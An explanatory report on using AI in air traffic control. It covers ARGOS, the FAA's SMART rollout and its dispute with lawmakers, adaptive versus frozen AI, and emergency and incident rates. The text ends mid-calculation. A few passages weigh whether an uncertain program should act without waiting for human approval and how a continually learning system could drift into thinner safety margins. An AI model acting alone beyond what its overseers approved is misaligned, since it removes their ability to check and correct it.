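# Automated air traffic control by AI: anomalies, emergencies and the time to respond

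## What air traffic controllers do and how much is automated today

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, on the runway and in the air, and keeps them moving without needless delay. Controllers follow the traffic on radar displays or through tower windows and give pilots instructions by radio. They also help when something goes wrong on board, such as when an engine fails, smoke fills the cockpit or a passenger collapses. Software already does much of the supporting work, including drawing the radar picture, passing flight details from one control room to the next and sounding alarms. At the end of 2026, people still decide where each aircraft should go.

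### One flight, gate to gate

Before an airliner bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington leaves the gate in Boston, a controller in the Boston tower gives the crew a clearance, which is an instruction or permission from air traffic control. This first clearance contains the route, an initial height and a four-digit code for the transponder, which reports the aircraft's identity and height to surveillance systems. One tower controller then guides the aircraft along the taxiways, and another manages the runway and decides when the crew may take off. The runway controller judges mostly by eye, but larger airports also have a surface radar to help at night or in fog.

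Soon after take-off the crew switches radio frequency to talk to approach control, a radar room that handles departures as well as arrivals within roughly 40 miles of the airport. Higher up, the flight passes to an en route centre. The United States has 22 of these, and each divides its airspace into sectors, blocks that one controller or a small team looks after. Before the aircraft crosses from one sector into the next, their controllers agree on where the transfer will happen and how high the aircraft will be. Near Washington, the en route centre hands the flight to approach control, which then hands it to the tower. In about an hour and a half of flying the crew may speak to a dozen controllers, most of whom handle the flight for only a few minutes.

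Controllers track aircraft using several kinds of surveillance. Primary radar detects echoes from anything that reflects its signal and gives only a position. Secondary radar queries an aircraft's transponder, which replies with the aircraft's identity and height. Most airliners also broadcast their own satellite-derived position about once a second. A long-range radar antenna takes around 12 seconds to rotate once, so a position on a display that relies on it can be that old. If the transponder fails, the controller may see only a radar echo, without the aircraft's identity or height.

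Controllers give most instructions by voice. The controller gives the call sign and, say, a new height, the pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes such as misheard numbers and corrects them. Each readback takes several seconds on a frequency where only one person can speak at a time. En route centres can send routine clearances as text over a data link, but pilots take longer to answer those, so controllers use voice for anything urgent.

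Controllers must maintain the separation minimum, the least distance allowed between two aircraft. In en route airspace this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. Closer to an airport, with good radar coverage, a horizontal minimum of 3 nautical miles is common. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close a 5-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

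Good controllers therefore aim for more than the minimum separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the main British air traffic provider, teaches trainees to aim for "ensured separation", which means that aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. The controller clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other, so that both can carry on safely if the radio fails. To finish the climb sooner, the controller can turn the second aircraft to pass behind the first, and only then clear the first to climb through. NATS grades trainees on this under "safety", one of six areas of competence. The others are controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication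 and human factors, which includes how well a trainee recovers from a mistake. A program meant to replace a controller would need competence in all six areas, unless someone else handled some of them.

### Three layers, from months to seconds

Protection against collision comes in layers, and each looks a different distance into the future.

| Layer | How far ahead it looks | Who or what acts | Software in late 2026 |
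|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic planning | Hours or more | Planning staff and airlines change departure times and routes | Forecasts demand and recommends changes |
| Tactical control | Minutes | A controller decides and instructs; pilots carry it out | Predicts flight paths and flags conflicts |
| Safety nets | Seconds to about two minutes | Ground alarms prompt the controller; equipment on board orders the pilots to climb or descend | Detects the danger and, on board, chooses the manoeuvre |

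A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft if nobody acts. Planning reduces the number of conflicts by preventing too many aircraft from arriving in one place at once, and tactical control resolves those that remain. A safety net operates after both have failed, and it is the only layer in which a machine already chooses the manoeuvre. An airliner's collision avoidance system, for example, instructs the pilots without involving a controller.

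Once the crew has reported an emergency, most of the work falls to the middle layer, the tactical controller. The controller clears other traffic out of the way, offers the nearest suitable runway and calls the fire service, while keeping every other aircraft in the sector apart. Planners cannot know in advance that an engine will catch fire. Safety nets detect that two aircraft are converging or that one is descending towards high ground, but not that a pilot is short of fuel or that a cabin has lost pressure. AI could therefore improve planning a great deal without changing the tactical controller's job in an emergency.

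### How far software can take over a decision

A controller's decisions can be automated to different degrees. Suppose two airliners at the same height will pass too close in eight minutes. Software that *advises* shows the controller a remedy, such as a small left turn for one of them, and the controller gives that instruction or a different one. Software that *acts with approval* prepares the instruction and sends it once the controller accepts. Software that *acts under supervision* sends the instruction itself while a controller watches and can override it. Software that *acts alone* sends it with nobody watching that pair of aircraft, although it may still be able to query a person, called a human consultant, before acting.

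The differences matter most when time is short. Approval adds a person's reaction time to every instruction. Supervision removes that delay but protects the aircraft only if the supervisor spots a bad instruction in time to reverse it.

### Tactical control: tools that warn, and a prototype that would act

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in use anywhere automates the controller's decisions. Tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, and the controller works out what to do. Arrival-sequencing software is a partial exception, since it has for years shown controllers how many minutes an inbound aircraft should lose or gain, but controllers still choose the headings and heights that keep aircraft apart. In simulators, several groups have programs that direct traffic. One is the "digital controller" that Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, describes in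 *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*. DLR has tried it out with European controllers, with the aim of letting one person run a position alone.

Carvell and colleagues judge the closest thing to an exception to be ARGOS, a prototype at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre. EUROCONTROL, the European intergovernmental body for air traffic management, runs this centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system would find the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones to the controller and "even autonomously execute them under certain conditions", for example with night traffic. On the scale above, it would begin by advising controllers and end by acting without anyone's approval for some traffic.

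*ADVANCED AUTOMATION IN ATC AT EUROCONTROL MAASTRICHT UAC*, a set of slides by Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, sets out how ARGOS should choose its solutions. They must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead, a margin that widens as prediction becomes less certain. Within that limit, the software tries to send each aircraft straight to its exit point, climb it early and bring it down late. It must also keep aircraft inside the sector, and its solutions must be stable. These aims and rules are written by hand, which fits Carvell and colleagues' description of a system built on heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than state-of-the-art AI. Machine learning has a smaller role in the plans. A model trained on past flights would use factors such as an aircraft's type, its operator and the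 temperature to estimate how fast it will fly, climb or descend.

The slides also address the readback problem. ARGOS would send a new height by data link, then check the height the crew had selected, which the aircraft transmits to the ground. For a change of route, it would check the planned path in the aircraft's computer. For routine clearances, this is arguably a better check than a voice readback, which confirms only that the pilot heard the instruction. However, it requires working equipment at both ends and a crew with time to attend to the message.

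The order in which Maastricht wants to automate affects how emergencies would be handled. Hendrickx described two paths. In the first, software gradually takes over more functions for all traffic, and at one stage people have to monitor highly automated decisions that nobody designed with their needs in mind. In the second, which Maastricht chose, full automation begins early in a constrained setting and expands from there. Maastricht plans to fully automate separation in what it calls basic scenarios and provide decision support in complex ones, so that controllers can "focus on the real, challenging work". An emergency would presumably count as complex and go to a person. But a quiet night flight stops being basic if its crew smells smoke, and the scheme then relies on something noticing the change and on a controller being ready to take over. Hendrickx listed the sorting of traffic into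 basic and non-basic as an advanced requirement, not an initial one.

The best recent evidence of ARGOS's status is a call for tenders that closed on 22 June 2026, EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026). EUROCONTROL was seeking a programmer for the project's controller interface, which means the product was still in development. Nothing in the notice suggests that ARGOS had begun to direct live traffic, so the January description of a prototype outside operation still held in the middle of the year.

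### Traffic planning: SMART

The AI system that drew the most political attention in 2026 belongs to the planning layer. On 22 June the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston start-up. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, and the company beat Palantir and Thales to it, as Will Guisbond reported for the trade publication The Air Current. It covers two pieces of software. One will replace the ageing system that collects aircraft positions and trajectories for traffic planners. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), uses those data to make forecasts and recommendations. In its announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA promised that the two together would reveal delays and the spare airspace to relieve them "days, weeks,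 and even months in advance".

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace. It then recommends other departure times or routes. The FAA writes that SMART can "identify potential conflicts before they occur". These appear to be clashes between timetables and capacity rather than aircraft on course to collide, since FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford spoke at the award of "thousands of scheduling conflicts". The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

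The FAA first used SMART on 21 September 2026, in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. On 10 November it announced an extension to all 22 en route centres. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward suggestions to the national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to individual facilities, and they affect controllers' traffic only if local managers adopt them.

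According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That averages fewer than four flights a day. These figures measure efficiency and don't show whether SMART makes flights more or less safe.

In a letter dated 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers called for a pause in the use of SMART, writing that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff on the tool. According to Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and insisted that controllers would always control the airspace. The department added that the tool does not actively manage planes in the sky. Representative Don Beyer signed the letter, although he had already said that a conversation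 with Bedford eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that Democrats on the House transportation committee also wanted the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had assessed the risks.

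The pace of the rollout sharpened the dispute. In mid-September Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA deployed the system nationally on day 50. A group of 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had still received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated". They asked what would happen in an outage and whether managers had retaliated against employees who questioned the schedule, and set a deadline of 30 November for a reply. Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART because the platform does not feed information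 directly into the air traffic control system.

That reply deals well with the fear that a software crash would cut off controllers' view of traffic or send aircraft wrong instructions. It deals less well with the risk of a poor forecast. If several layers of managers accepted one, too many aircraft could still arrive in one sector, and the controller there would have to handle them. Only the validation records that the lawmakers requested could show how likely this is.

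Other critics complain that SMART leaves the bigger problems of air traffic control unsolved, Rose reported on launch day in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). A week earlier, GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026) had faulted the FAA for lacking a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule for its wider modernisation programme.

SMART does not handle emergencies. It does not issue clearances or talk to pilots. A crew that declares an emergency over Washington speaks to a human controller, who decides what to do without SMART. It might help afterwards. If a disabled aircraft blocks a runway for two hours, planners have to delay or reroute the flights due to land there, and the FAA counts runway closures among the disruptions that its new planning software should help manage.

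## The arguments for and against using adaptive AI

SMART leaves the tactical controller's job as it was. Some researchers want to find out whether AI could do that job too, and the case for trying runs roughly as follows:

1. Traffic is growing, while controllers are scarce and take years to train.
2. One person can follow only so many aircraft, so more traffic needs either more controllers or machines that share the work.
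3. The work suits machine learning, because it has explicit rules, large records of past flights and good simulators.
4. Programs with fixed rules fail in situations that their designers did not foresee, and such situations do arise.
5. Therefore the work should go to a program that can adapt.

### Traffic and staffing

US controllers guide more than 16 million flights a year and recently handled a record of over 57,000 in one day, according to their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). In its Labor Day statement, NATCA (2026) called its members "a critically staffed workforce".

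Official figures partly support the complaint. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 certified controllers. In April 2026 the agency had about 11,000, with another 4,000 in training. A new hire needs two to three years to certify, and many never do. The FAA expects 743 trainees to drop out of its academy in fiscal 2026, more than three times the number of controllers it expects to retire. It plans to hire 6,900 people over three years, yet forecasts only 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, about 1,250 short of the target, although trainees already work some positions and fill part of the gap. The shortage is much worse at some facilities. The radar facility for New York's airports had 112 certified controllers in September 2025 against a target of 160. Overtime, much of it mandatory, makes up the difference. The overtime rate rose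 from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025.

The plan also contains good evidence against using the shortage to argue for AI. US traffic is 16% below its level in 2000, while the total number of controllers, including trainees, is only 3% lower. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and local managers draw up the rosters by hand. The FAA calculates that better scheduling could raise the four hours to five, enough to meet the target. If that is right, rostering software would close the gap without any program giving instructions to aircraft.

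NATCA disputes the target. The trade publication AIN (2026) reported that it was 14,633 a year earlier. The FAA lowered it mainly by cutting the "availability factor", roughly the number of controllers it must employ for each one it needs on duty, from 2.14 to 1.87. With the old factor, the new target would be about 14,400, so nearly all of the reduction comes from an assumption about controllers' working time rather than from lower demand. The union had no part in preparing the plan and called the target "inaccurate" (Niles, *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*). The magazine Flying reports that NATCA also thinks the new model is based on faulty research. The union has an interest in a high target, as an agency under criticism does in a low one.

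In Britain, NATS expects jet travel to grow by 2% a year, or about a fifth over a decade. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine Aerospace America that British controllers already handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day, and that the number of controllers may not keep pace with demand. NATS thinks AI could be part of the solution but has not decided what role it should play.

Controllers are under pressure, but that doesn't by itself favour using AI in the tactical role. In Senate testimony, the FAA's Bedford instead proposed planning further ahead, moving "from a purely tactical air traffic management system to a strategic one".

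### How well the task suits a learning program

When a sector gets too busy, a second or third controller can help, or supervisors can split the sector in two. Each split adds handovers, which limits how many times a sector can be split. Controllers also have weaknesses that extra staff do not remove. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) found that they are poor at watching for rare, unexpected events and tend to see what they expect to see. They also struggle to project several flight paths forward at once. Software that never tires could help with all of these problems.

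It is less clear that such software would need to make decisions. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, warnings had appeared on the tower controllers' screens at least 20 seconds before the collision, and the controllers had tried to alert both aircraft. Since software had already detected the danger, an AI would have had to detect it sooner or respond to it better to prevent the collision.

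A large amount of training data is available. NATS made ten million flight records available to Project Bluebird, its research programme with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to develop AI controllers. Karp and Iannotta write that some of Bluebird's methods need only half a million flights. Bluebird also uses the records to calibrate a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace in which the programs can practise. The simulation has to include ordinary uncertainty, because a controller never knows exactly how strong the wind is or how fast an aircraft will climb.

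Nearly all of those flights must have been uneventful, however, which weakens the argument where it matters most. A program can learn from the records how to manage an ordinary day, but the reason for wanting an adaptive program is to handle events that are not in the records. The National Research Council gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's radar facility with a mechanical digger. The committee thought that no safety analyst would have predicted that event or put a probability on it.

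In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is resistance to known or expected errors, from resilience, which is the ability to adapt to unforeseen events. A program that has practised ten thousand simulated engine failures may be very robust to them but may still cope badly with an unforeseen event like the digger.

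Bluebird's researchers are themselves cautious. They are testing how far they can get with a fully independent controller, but the Turing Institute said such a system "would rightly take a very long time to regulate". After the experiment, they plan to turn to more modest uses, such as decision support.

### Pritchett's objection and other criticisms

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer and pilot, led a National Academies study of controller staffing. In Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can't replace air traffic controllers*, she describes a small aircraft whose instruments can't confirm that its landing gear is down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels and reports that they seem to be down. The controller also asks for fire engines to stand by, and the aircraft lands safely.

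Pritchett argues that technology can execute only the functions its designers planned for, so it cannot modify standard procedures. Controllers can modify them, and they contribute most to safety in the worst conditions, such as when an aircraft has a severe fault or a security alert closes a large area of airspace. She writes that AI can follow procedures but is weak at adapting to unplanned events. She also considers it weak at teamwork, which controllers need because they can help an aircraft only by working with the people flying it.

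Other critics worry about the people who would work alongside the software. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and flying instructor, told Scientific American that "if you start depending on automation, you lower your guard". Controllers who seldom make decisions may also lose the ability to make them quickly. This objection is strongest against schemes that keep a human in reserve for emergencies, because that person would take over only in the most difficult situations.

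*Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (Higgins, 2025) reports that Patrick Arnzen, who runs the flight-training company Thrust Flight, argued that air traffic control is too complex for AI to react quickly enough. This is a weaker objection, because collision avoidance equipment already chooses a manoeuvre faster than a person could. It has some force against large language models, which can take many seconds to reason through a hard problem, but that limit does not apply to computers in general.

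NATCA's public position on new technology focuses on the controller. At an industry symposium in April 2026, its representative Dan Hamilton, from the San Francisco tower, spoke on a panel about how to build human performance into modernisation, training and safety assessments. NATCA (2026) reported that the aims are to preserve situational awareness, meaning a controller's grasp of what all the traffic is doing, and to manage mental workload. These aims do not imply that AI could never do the job, but they do set a test for any partial automation, since a controller who has lost track of the traffic cannot step in usefully.

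Accountability is another concern. Representative April McClain Delaney, who led the October letter about SMART, wanted the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reports that the lawmakers also asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to an accident. Responsibility is harder to assign when a program improvises an instruction and sends it, because no designer wrote that instruction and no controller approved it.

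### What general-purpose models change

Pritchett's premise, taken literally, no longer holds. The latest event her article cites is from November 2023, and the general-purpose models of 2026 routinely carry out tasks that their developers never listed. If given a description of the landing-gear problem, such a model could plausibly suggest a low pass by the tower, if only because pilots and controllers have often written about that manoeuvre. Cameras could supply the view from the tower. NATS has tested a system at Heathrow, called Aimee, that analyses panoramic video of the airfield and flags possible conflicts to controllers.

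Two parts of Pritchett's argument still hold. First, she notes that controllers may depart from procedure because they have the responsibility and flexibility to do so. A model that can devise a new procedure doesn't automatically have permission to use it, and a regulator would want evidence that its departures from the rules are good ones. Second, real emergencies seldom come with a clear description. Torsi and colleagues argue that people are particularly good at forming a plausible explanation from partial or ambiguous information. They wrote in 2025, and the gap between people and AI may have narrowed since. But a model's success at well-described problems is weak evidence that it can interpret a garbled radio call and a radar track that has begun to drift.

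The US government is not planning to rely on general-purpose models. According to Ryan, Transportation Secretary Duffy said in September 2026 that the tools his department was considering differ from those more advanced systems. Pritchett's premise therefore still fits much of the software that providers are likely to install soon.

### Adapting and adapting safely

An adaptive AI can produce a new response to a new situation, but the response is safe only if it keeps everyone out of danger, including people in aircraft that had no part in the original problem. Suppose a crew reports smoke, and the AI clears them straight to the nearest runway and turns two other aircraft out of the way, although no rule prescribes this. The plan may be excellent, but it may also be fatal if the runway is too short, a maintenance vehicle is on it, or one of the other crews misses the call. Ordinary traffic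 gives the AI little practice at checking for such problems, because ordinary flights go to runways that somebody has already checked.

Torsi and colleagues use the ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009 as an example of human resilience, and it also illustrates the difficulty. The controller quickly offered runways, a sensible response to a loss of thrust, but Captain Chesley Sullenberger turned them down because he judged that the aircraft could not reach them. A program in the controller's place would have needed both to offer the runways and to accept at once that the pilot knew better.

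Adaptability also makes an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and air traffic control depends on prediction. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between adaptability and predictability in air traffic management. Changing a route in real time makes the system more responsive, but it reduces the predictability that planners elsewhere in the network need. Predictability also matters within a sector, because pilots and neighbouring controllers work faster when they can guess the next instruction.

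Adaptive programs are harder to test than fixed ones. Testers can check a fixed program against a list of situations, each with a required response. An adaptive program is attractive because it should also respond well to situations missing from the list, but testers have no required response to check it against in those situations. The more widely a program can adapt, the more of its possible behaviour nobody has seen. Torsi and colleagues warn that learned models remain vulnerable outside the range of their training data. They want such systems to output confidence estimates, which would help, but these estimates come from the same training and can fail in the same situations.

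Designers can limit the danger by letting a program improvise only within fixed bounds, for instance by blocking any instruction that would break a separation minimum. This is probably the most practical compromise, but an emergency sometimes calls for an action that a sensible rule would normally forbid, such as landing on a closed runway.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

"Adaptive" can describe two designs. In the first, developers train a program and then freeze it, so its internal settings do not change in service. The program can still respond to new situations because its output depends on its input. For example, a frozen language model can use facts that a pilot gave it a moment ago. In the second, the program keeps learning in service, changing its settings as it gains experience. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for power-grid operators that would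 learn continuously from the operators' feedback.

Freezing the AI greatly helps safety because the program in the control room is the one that the testers examined. But its knowledge goes out of date as routes, aircraft types and traffic levels change, so developers must retrain and retest it from time to time. If every sector runs the same copy, they all share its hidden faults.

A program that keeps learning can stay current, but it changes after testing, so old test results no longer describe it. It may also learn bad habits from controllers, who sometimes take shortcuts that turn out fine, and could gradually treat a reduced safety margin as normal. Safety researchers call the human version of this "drift into failure". Torsi and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after years of successful missions had led NASA to discount warnings about foam striking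 the wing. A frozen model that saves notes from one shift to the next has some of the same problems, because its behaviour can change even though its settings do not.

Continued learning is less useful for emergencies than it seems, because it improves performance over many events and serious emergencies are rare in any one sector. When a crew is the first to face a new kind of failure, the program can help them only with what it could already do. The argument for adaptive AI therefore depends mainly on how well a frozen program handles situations it has never encountered.

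### When the program is unsure

In 1998 the National Research Council proposed that machines should take less of the decision when a task is more uncertain and risky. Designers of AI systems often apply a similar rule and have a program defer to a human when it is uncertain. In most work the delay does little harm, and a program that drafts contracts, for example, can wait until morning for an answer.

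Aircraft keep moving while the program waits for a human's answer. Mussi and colleagues use a term from power grids, the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose two aircraft will collide in 40 seconds, and a turn needs 25 seconds to work, counting the radio call and the pilot's reaction. That leaves 15 seconds to decide. If a human consultant needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, the answer will come too late to prevent the collision. But acting on an unchecked judgement could also kill people, so designers have to decide when an uncertain program should act without waiting for an answer.

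## How often emergencies occur and how fast they develop

Few problems in air traffic control have to be solved within seconds. An anomaly is any departure from what the procedures or the software were designed for, and many are harmless, such as a driver calling the tower on the wrong frequency. An emergency is an anomaly that threatens life and needs priority handling. Problems can start aboard one aircraft, between two aircraft that come too close, in the controllers' equipment, or outside the system, as with a thunderstorm. Official statistics cover cases of aircraft coming too close fairly well, but their coverage of the other three groups is patchy.

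### Trouble aboard one aircraft

Emergencies in flight include engine failures, smoke in the cabin, ill passengers, low fuel and radio failures. Regulators mostly publish rates for accidents, which include only the worst of these events. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 25 accidents to scheduled commercial flights in its European region in 2025, one of them fatal. That is 2.70 accidents per million departures, up from 2.46 in 2024. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, lists three fatal accidents in Europe in 2024, when EU operators made over 7.7 million flights. Emergencies must be far more common than accidents, because a crew that loses an engine and lands safely has usually not had an accident.

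US certification rules give a rough upper limit on how often engines fail. A twin-engined airliner may fly routes up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if its type has a record of no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A two-hour flight uses four engine-hours, so a type exactly at the limit would have a shutdown about once in 12,500 flights. Across Europe's 11 million flights a year, that would be more than two a day. Real engines should do better than the limit, and the rule does not cover every aircraft. Even so, a controller somewhere in Europe could easily face an engine failure every few days, though an individual pilot may have only one in a career, if any.

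### Aircraft too close together

On the ground, regulators count runway incursions. Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* that the FAA records one whenever an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on the protected area of a runway. AIN's *FAA Program Data Shows Runway Incursions Down 77% Where Geometry Was Fixed* (2026) puts the US total at close to 1,700 a year from 2019 to 2025, with 1,758 in 2024. NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, cites an FAA rate of 29.5 per million take-offs and landings in 2024, or about one in 34,000, down from 33.5 per million in 2023.

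Few runway incursions come close to a collision. The FAA reserves its two most serious categories for narrow escapes and events with a significant potential for collision. Ryan, in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, reports nine of these in fiscal 2024 and a 44% increase in 2025, which implies 13. With numbers this small, four more events in a year are weak evidence of a trend.

*NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* (Blajev, 2025), a EUROCONTROL study, examined how 291 severe incidents from 2024 began and what stopped them, using data from 33 European air traffic providers. Of these incidents, 97 were losses of separation en route, 147 were losses of separation around airports and 47 were runway incursions. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) gives 11.1 million flights in 2025, up 4.1%, so there were about 10.7 million in 2024. That makes roughly 27 severe incidents per million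 flights, though the 33 providers may not cover exactly the same area as the flight count.

| Event | Rate | How often across the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| US runway incursion, 2024 | 29.5 per million take-offs and landings | Four or five a day |
| Severe US runway incursion, fiscal 2024 | About 1 in 195 incursions | Every six weeks |
| Severe loss of separation en route, Europe, 2024 | About 9 per million flights | Every four days |
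| Severe loss of separation around airports, Europe, 2024 | About 14 per million flights | Every two or three days |
| Severe runway incursion, Europe, 2024 | About 4 per million flights | Every eight days |
| Accident, ICAO's European region, 2025 | 2.70 per million departures | Every two weeks |

The American and European figures for severe incursions are not comparable, because the FAA and the European providers grade severity by different methods.

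In all three European settings, more than half of the severe incidents began with controllers. En route, 50 of the 97 came from what EUROCONTROL calls a "blind spot", in which a controller clears one aircraft to a new height or heading and overlooks another close by. Around airports, 54% came from poor planning or spacing of the traffic. On runways, controllers' actions led to 53%. In the United States, by contrast, pilots caused nearly 62% of the 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024, according to Ryan, but nearly all of those were minor. An automated controller that made no mistakes would prevent many emergencies, but it would still have to cope with the mistakes of pilots and drivers.

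### When the control equipment fails

On 28 April 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who handle approaches to Newark, one of New York's three main airports, lost radar and radio for up to about 90 seconds. The FAA blamed a telecommunications fault. The same controllers lost both again for about 90 seconds before dawn on 9 May. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 6 nautical miles in that time, twice the usual separation minimum near an airport.

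A controller with no radio cannot turn an aircraft, so neither better judgement nor a quicker decision would have helped during those 90 seconds. An AI using the same communication lines would also have been cut off. A controller can protect against such a failure only by ensuring separation in advance. Once communication fails, the aircraft depend on their own collision avoidance equipment and on their pilots seeing other aircraft.

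A radio failure can also affect a single call. FOX 5 DC's *NTSB report details radio issue before Marine One, jet loss of separation* describes a case from August 2026. The crew of a helicopter carrying the US president must call the airport tower three minutes before leaving, so that the tower can stop departures. The crew tried at least twice but could not get through. The controller, who had not received the three-minute warning, cleared an airliner for take-off. Later radio checks found no fault.

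Blajev treats failed or missing equipment as a factor in other incidents and does not give it a separate rate. Such incidents are few but tend to go badly. Only one severe en route incident in 2024 involved an aircraft without a working transponder, and none of the defences the study lists stopped it. Around airports, collision avoidance equipment was unavailable in about a tenth of severe incidents, mostly because one of the two craft, usually a drone, carried no transponder.

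### Storms and satellite interference

Official statistics measure the effect of weather mainly as delay. According to EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report (PRR) 2024*, en route delay averaged 2.13 minutes per flight in 2024. Delays were the highest in decades, which EUROCONTROL attributed to a few overloaded control centres and more disruption from weather. The average fell to 1.7 minutes in 2025.

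Delay is a poor measure of danger because it partly results from measures that keep flights safe. The number of severe incidents in which a crew was steering around weather is a better measure. Blajev found nine of these en route in 2024, fewer than one per million flights. In eight of the nine, the controller overlooked a nearby aircraft when giving an instruction.

Interference with satellite navigation can affect many aircraft at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. An airliner's broadcast position comes from the same signals, so a controller who relies on it may get bad data at the same time as the crew. Radar still works, but a program trained mostly on broadcast positions would need to detect when they differ from radar positions.

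### Rare for one controller, daily for a country

If each of the 1,758 runway incursions in fiscal 2024 involved one of the FAA's roughly 11,000 certified controllers, that is 0.16 per controller per year, or about one every six years. The rate is higher for tower controllers, because many of the 11,000 work in radar rooms and never handle a runway. Counting by airport avoids this problem and gives three or four incursions per tower per year, since the United States has around 520 civilian airports with towers.

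There were only nine severe incursions, so the intervals between them are far longer. An average tower would have one every 58 years. Across all certified controllers, there is about one per 1,200 years of work, so someone who spends 30 years in the job has about a 1 in 40 chance of handling one. Nationally, one occurs every six weeks.

Most controllers will never face one of these rare events at work, so they have to practise them in a simulator. A program installed in all 520 towers would have to handle every one. Its developers could retrain it after each event, but any fault in how it handled them would also recur every six weeks.

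### What the counts leave out

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in March 2025 that the FAA had no integrated way to analyse its incursion data. According to AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025), the agency mostly studied airports one at a time, and its divisions did not fully share their information. It could therefore miss a pattern across many airports even if it counted incursions adequately.

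Some events, such as encounters with drones, are recorded only if someone happens to see them, so their true number is unknown. The number of severe incidents around European airports that reached the last line of defence was higher in 2024 than in the two years before. Blajev attributes this to drones on final approach paths that pilots noticed only as they flew past.

The total also depends on how serious an event must be to count. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports that initial findings after the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport included more than 15,000 near misses between airliners and helicopters at that airport from October 2021 to December 2024. That is about 13 a day, compared with nine severe runway incursions in a year for the whole country. "Near miss" must have been a much looser category, but those events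 were also a warning before the collision, which killed 67 people.

The European sample has the opposite problem. It contains only severe incidents, so it leaves out conflicts that controllers spotted early and solved. Blajev warns that measuring how well the defences work would require data on milder incidents too. Investigators also often lack the information to say how each defence performed.

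### The time budget

A controller can prevent a collision only if

time available > detection + decision + transmission + the pilot's understanding + the manoeuvre.

Suppose two jets at the same height are flying straight at each other at 480 knots each. They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so the last 5 miles take just under 19 seconds. If the controller has one of them climb 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, the climb takes 30 seconds, so it would not be finished in time even if it began the moment the jets were 5 miles apart.

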